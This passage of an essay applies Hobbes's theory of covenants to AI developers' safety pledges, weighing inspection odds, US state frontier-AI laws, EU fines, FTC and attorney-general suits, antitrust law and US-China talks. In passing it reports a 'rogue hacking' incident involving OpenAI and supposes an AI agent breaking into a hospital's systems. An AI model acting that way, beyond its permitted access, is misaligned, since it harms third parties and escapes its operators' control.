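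Verification can be useful without being very reliable. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1. If a country that cheats has a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time, its expected payoff is 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, so it gains nothing by cheating. Monitoring this reliable would discourage a rival that weighs the payoffs, but a reckless one that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

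For the same reason, a clean report is weak evidence, but it can still raise a developer's confidence past the threshold. Suppose a developer is 75 per cent confident in its partner, and inspectors with a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat find nothing. The odds rise from 3 to 1 to about 4.4 to 1, and confidence rises to just over 81 per cent, which passes the threshold.

The margin would be smaller between companies of similar strength. If Gan's second country had as much computing power as the first, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, which also suggests a smaller margin. But they can probably admit inspectors more easily than rival governments can.

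Most of these checks show what a party has done, from which others must infer its intentions. The methods that come closest to showing intentions directly rely on people. Scher's list of 28 methods includes protected channels for whistleblowers, and regular statements in which five or more employees from different divisions declare that no prohibited research is under way or planned. A developer could still obtain a false statement, but it would have to deceive or recruit several employees.

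OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research restricts evidence of this sort. According to the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The four claims Apollo will assess also concern the behavior of OpenAI's models, not the company's intentions.

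## Whether developers already stand under a common power

Hobbes lets suspicion void a covenant only where nobody can make the parties keep it, and AI companies may not be in that position. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, and an American court can seize a company's property or jail its executives. If the state is already a common power over both companies, the one due to act first can't hold back because it suspects the other won't follow.

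### What a common power has to do

For Hobbes, a common power must have the right and the force to compel both parties equally, and must threaten a punishment greater than the benefit of breaking the covenant. A strong government can fail this test if no law covers the promise, or if the penalty does not outweigh the benefit of breaking it.

American courts come close to being a common power in Hobbes's sense for ordinary contracts. If two developers signed a lawful contract to test their systems before release, and only one complied, it could sue the other. A court would normally award only what that developer had lost, which might be less than the other had gained by breaking the contract. But safety pledges are rarely contracts between rivals, so the state usually needs some other law to enforce them.

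A Hobbesian could object that the size of a fine does not measure a sovereign's power. In chapter 18, Hobbes argues that covenants get their force from the public sword, held by a sovereign whose hands nobody has tied, and a legislature can always raise a fine or shut a company down. However, a developer deciding whether to hold back a system this month needs to know what its rival fears this month. Suppose the rival would gain *B* by breaking its pledge, and the state would catch it with probability *q* and fine it *F*. Breaking the pledge then pays unless

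*qF* > *B*.

Hobbes requires a punishment greater than the benefit people expect from breaking their covenant, but that is enough to deter them only if the state catches everyone who does so. If it catches half of those who break their pledges, it has to threaten a punishment more than twice as large as the benefit.

### State laws that enforce a developer's own framework

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws for companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. Under *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and "comply with" it. New York's *S. 8828*, which amended the state's RAISE Act, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) impose the same duty. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the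 three laws together amount to a national standard in practice.

The table adds the European Union's AI Act, which works differently.

| Law | What a large developer must do | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and keep to it | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026; no known penalty |
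| New York RAISE Act | Publish a framework and keep to it | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a framework, keep to it and hire an outside auditor every year | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, whatever its own policy promises | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026; no known penalty |

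The state laws therefore require a developer both to publish a pledge and to keep it. They also give the state a claim when a developer breaks its pledge. Hobbes says that private people may forgive one another's debts but not robberies, because a robbery also injures the commonwealth. Breaking a pledge is now like robbery in this respect, since California's attorney general could sue OpenAI and Anthropic for it even if they had agreed to excuse each other.

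Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, so a developer that holds back cannot sue a rival that does not. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits over violations. California has no such express bar. It also lets safety staff sue employers that retaliate against them for reporting dangers, which makes the attorney general more likely to hear about a breach.

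A developer can also change what it has to comply with. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the justification. The laws require a framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds, but the developer chooses the thresholds. If the framework contains a release clause, the developer can use it as written and still comply with the law.

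So these laws give a developer less reason to fear that a competitor will secretly ignore its own framework, but no less reason to fear that the competitor will openly rewrite it. The Illinois audits should help with secret breaches. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, which covers any material departures from the law. Rivals won't have this evidence until 2028.

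California is also not a sovereign in Hobbes's sense. Federal law overrides SB 53 where the two conflict, so Congress could remove the duty without replacing it.

### What the European Union compels

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies the most capable general-purpose models as having "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Because the law imposes these duties, a developer cannot escape them by rewriting its own policy.

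The Act does not turn every voluntary pledge into law. A company that had promised to pause at a certain danger level could drop the promise and still comply if it reduced the risk in some other way. The EU's code of practice for these models is closer to the American approach, because companies that sign it commit to writing a safety framework and following it. Signing is optional, but the Commission takes these commitments into account when it sets a fine.

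The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the developer withdraw it. That power fits Hobbes's phrase about compelling performance better than a fine does, because a company can treat a fine as a cost and carry on. But this power covers only the EU market, and a company could keep developing the same model elsewhere.

### A million dollars against a developer's revenue

In August 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, or about $124,000 a minute. California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about eight minutes of that revenue, and New York's of $3 million equals about 24 minutes. For the smallest company these laws cover, with annual revenue just over $500 million, the California maximum is less than a day's revenue.

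Suppose a developer of Anthropic's size could raise one month's revenue by 1 per cent by releasing a system before finishing the tests it had promised. A month's revenue is about $5.4 billion, so the developer would gain about $54 million. California would have to prove 54 violations and win the maximum for each to cancel that gain. A European fine of 3 per cent of $65 billion would be $1.95 billion, and even a 3 per cent chance of it would outweigh the $54 million. These figures overstate the European fine by treating the running rate as a full year's revenue, and the gain by counting revenue as profit.

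Legislators once considered larger penalties. A California Legislature analysis records that amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* describes a similar cut in New York, where the original maximums were $10 million and $30 million. California's original maximum would have equaled about 81 minutes of Anthropic's revenue, so it would also have been too small to compel performance, as Hobbes requires.

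A developer that is caught loses more than the fine. A lawsuit takes up executives' time, exposes internal messages and may drive customers away. For a company with a reputation for safety, these losses could easily exceed $1 million. But Hobbes requires punishment by the common power, and people can inflict bad publicity even where no common power exists.

### Whether a broken pledge counts as deception

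California made a greater threat in November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for public nuisance and under the Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. News accounts of the suit do not mention SB 53, which may have been a poor fit for the Hugging Face attack because most of the incidents that developers must report under it involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale.

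The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is also small. Bonta seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), so the state would need 21,600 violations to match the $54 million in the example. The count could get that high, because California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a company misled.

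Bonta has also asked for stronger remedies. The Associated Press reported that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he calls dangerous. Taking the profits would remove the benefit of the breach, however large, and the penalties would then make the punishment greater than that benefit. But a company that expected to be caught only half the time could still profit. A court order would make it harder to repeat the breach, since a judge can keep increasing the penalty until the company obeys.

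Bonta has not yet proved his claims, and California has financial reasons to be lenient with AI companies. The Los Angeles Times reported that AI-related venture capital in the state reached $366 billion in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The state still sued one of the two companies, which is some evidence that it can act against a company it benefits from.

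The federal government has a similar route through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*), looking into "unfair or deceptive acts" (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). In October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents and safeguards, along with some of their marketing (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). When the investigation became public, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

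The FTC can treat a public statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Whether a safety pledge qualifies depends partly on its tense, which also matters for Hobbes. Investigators can check whether a present-tense claim such as "We test our models under strict controls" is true. But if a company promises "We will pause if our safeguards fall short" and later changes its mind, a prosecutor may have to show that it never meant to pause, or that it kept advertising the promise after abandoning it. Bonta's case relies on present-tense claims, since he says OpenAI assured the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight.

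The FTC has enforced privacy promises in this way. In 2011 it charged Facebook with telling users they could keep their information private and then sharing it. Facebook settled and accepted an order governing its conduct. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its previous year's revenue, over charges that it had violated the order. A penalty of that size could meet Hobbes's test, but it came eight years after the original charge.

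Deception law would do little for a rival, however, because it protects consumers and a company can avoid liability by openly withdrawing a promise. When Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would no longer commit to pausing alone, it stopped giving customers the impression that it would. A signatory to the White House accord might face a deception claim if it falsely advertised compliance, even though, according to ABC News, President Trump called the accord only "morally" binding.

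### Whether enforcement produces weaker pledges

If the state punishes a company for breaking its own promises, the company has a reason to promise less. A developer that writes "we will not release this model until outside experts approve it" takes on a legal risk that its rival avoids by writing "we will consider expert advice". The first developer can then be sued for falling short of its promise even if it is more careful than its rival.

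SB 53 probably did not lead Anthropic to make its promise to pause conditional, although the change came the month after the law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Anthropic gave several other reasons for the change, and it had loosened the policy before California had any such law. A fine worth eight minutes of revenue is also unlikely to have made the difference. If such penalties are too small to keep a company to its word, they are probably too small to make it rewrite its policy.

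The objection will become stronger if penalties rise. A fine of $2 billion for breaking its own framework would give a company's lawyers a strong reason to remove every firm commitment from it. A legislature could prevent this by setting the minimum standard itself and leaving companies free to promise more, as the EU has partly done. It could also require a delay between announcing a weaker framework and acting on it, because under the present 30-day rule a rival may learn of a change only after it has happened.

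Even a weakened framework can be worth enforcing, because a first performer needs to know what its rival will do. It may learn more from a modest promise that the rival must keep than from an ambitious one that the rival can drop. If a developer is certain to spend two weeks on testing, a competitor can safely do the same.

### When the law forbids rivals to agree

Competition law, by contrast, discourages developers from agreeing with one another to hold back their products. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement of this kind between competitors is a classic example. A company can face a criminal fine of up to $100 million, 100 times California's maximum for breaking a safety framework. Its executives can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

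Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and told the engineers to take that argument to Congress. Developers who agreed to postpone their next models because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

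Developers would run less antitrust risk by agreeing on how to test models than on when to release them. American courts often weigh the benefits of a shared technical standard against its harm to competition, and a standard does less harm if each company remains free to choose its release date. A company can also decide on its own to delay a model, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. Public offers to stop if others stop are harder to classify, because the FTC has sometimes treated an invitation to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted. Antitrust law may be one reason developers publish separate policies instead of signing covenants with one another.

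For Hobbes, a covenant binds only where no law forbids its performance. If competition law forbids two American developers to agree on a pause, the common power that would otherwise secure their covenant makes it void from the start, however much they trust each other and however well inspectors can check compliance.

Hobbes would probably have approved of the suspicion behind such a law. In chapter 22 of *Leviathan* he says that leagues among subjects "savour of unlawful design". He argues that subjects do not need leagues for protection, because they can get their rights from the sovereign, and that private people who combine their strength for an unknown purpose endanger the public. He also thought companies of merchants were useful when they acted together in foreign markets but harmful when they kept the same monopoly at home.

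A case from the car industry supports him. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The companies could lawfully cooperate on the technology, but they used their meetings to avoid improving it. AI developers who met to discuss safety could likewise settle on the least testing that any of them wanted to do.

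Hobbes's objection to leagues is weaker when the sovereign knows their purpose and can control them. Congress could exempt a safety agreement from competition law if an official approved its terms and watched for abuse. It could also order the delay itself, so that developers would not need an agreement. American law already lets competitors lobby together for such a rule. A developer that says it would slow down if the law allowed cooperation can therefore lobby for one, and Hobbes's first law of nature would require it to try.

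### American and Chinese developers

Hobbes requires a power that can compel both parties equally, and no legislature has that power over a company in California and a company in China, because they have different sovereigns. New York's law covers foreign companies whose models operate in the state, so a Chinese developer selling there could owe the state a safety framework. But New York cannot inspect a laboratory in Beijing, and its fines would matter only to a company with property or customers in America.

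The American and Chinese governments are in the same position toward each other as Hobbes's kings, whose leagues last until one side has just cause for distrust. They took a small step toward cooperation in September 2026. After a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Beijing called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

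Such a channel can prevent some mistakes. If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into a hospital's computers in the other, the victim's government might think it was an attack. A quick explanation could keep the accident from becoming a new cause of fear.

But the dialogue gives neither government the right or the force to compel the other. As announced, it does not limit what either country's developers may build, and it creates no inspectors, judge or penalty. Even a promise to pause made through it would be a covenant of mutual trust between sovereigns, and each would judge for itself whether suspicion of the other had released it from the promise.

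An American developer cannot use this as a general excuse at home. SB 53 has no exception for foreign competition, so a company that promised in its framework to finish certain tests before release must finish them even if a Chinese rival skips them. The company can write such an exception into its framework, though, and some commitments already depend, in effect, on foreign rivals. Anthropic's pledge to match its competitors' safeguards applies only if it has strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model. If one of them were a Chinese company that allowed no inspections, Anthropic might never have enough evidence for the pledge to apply.
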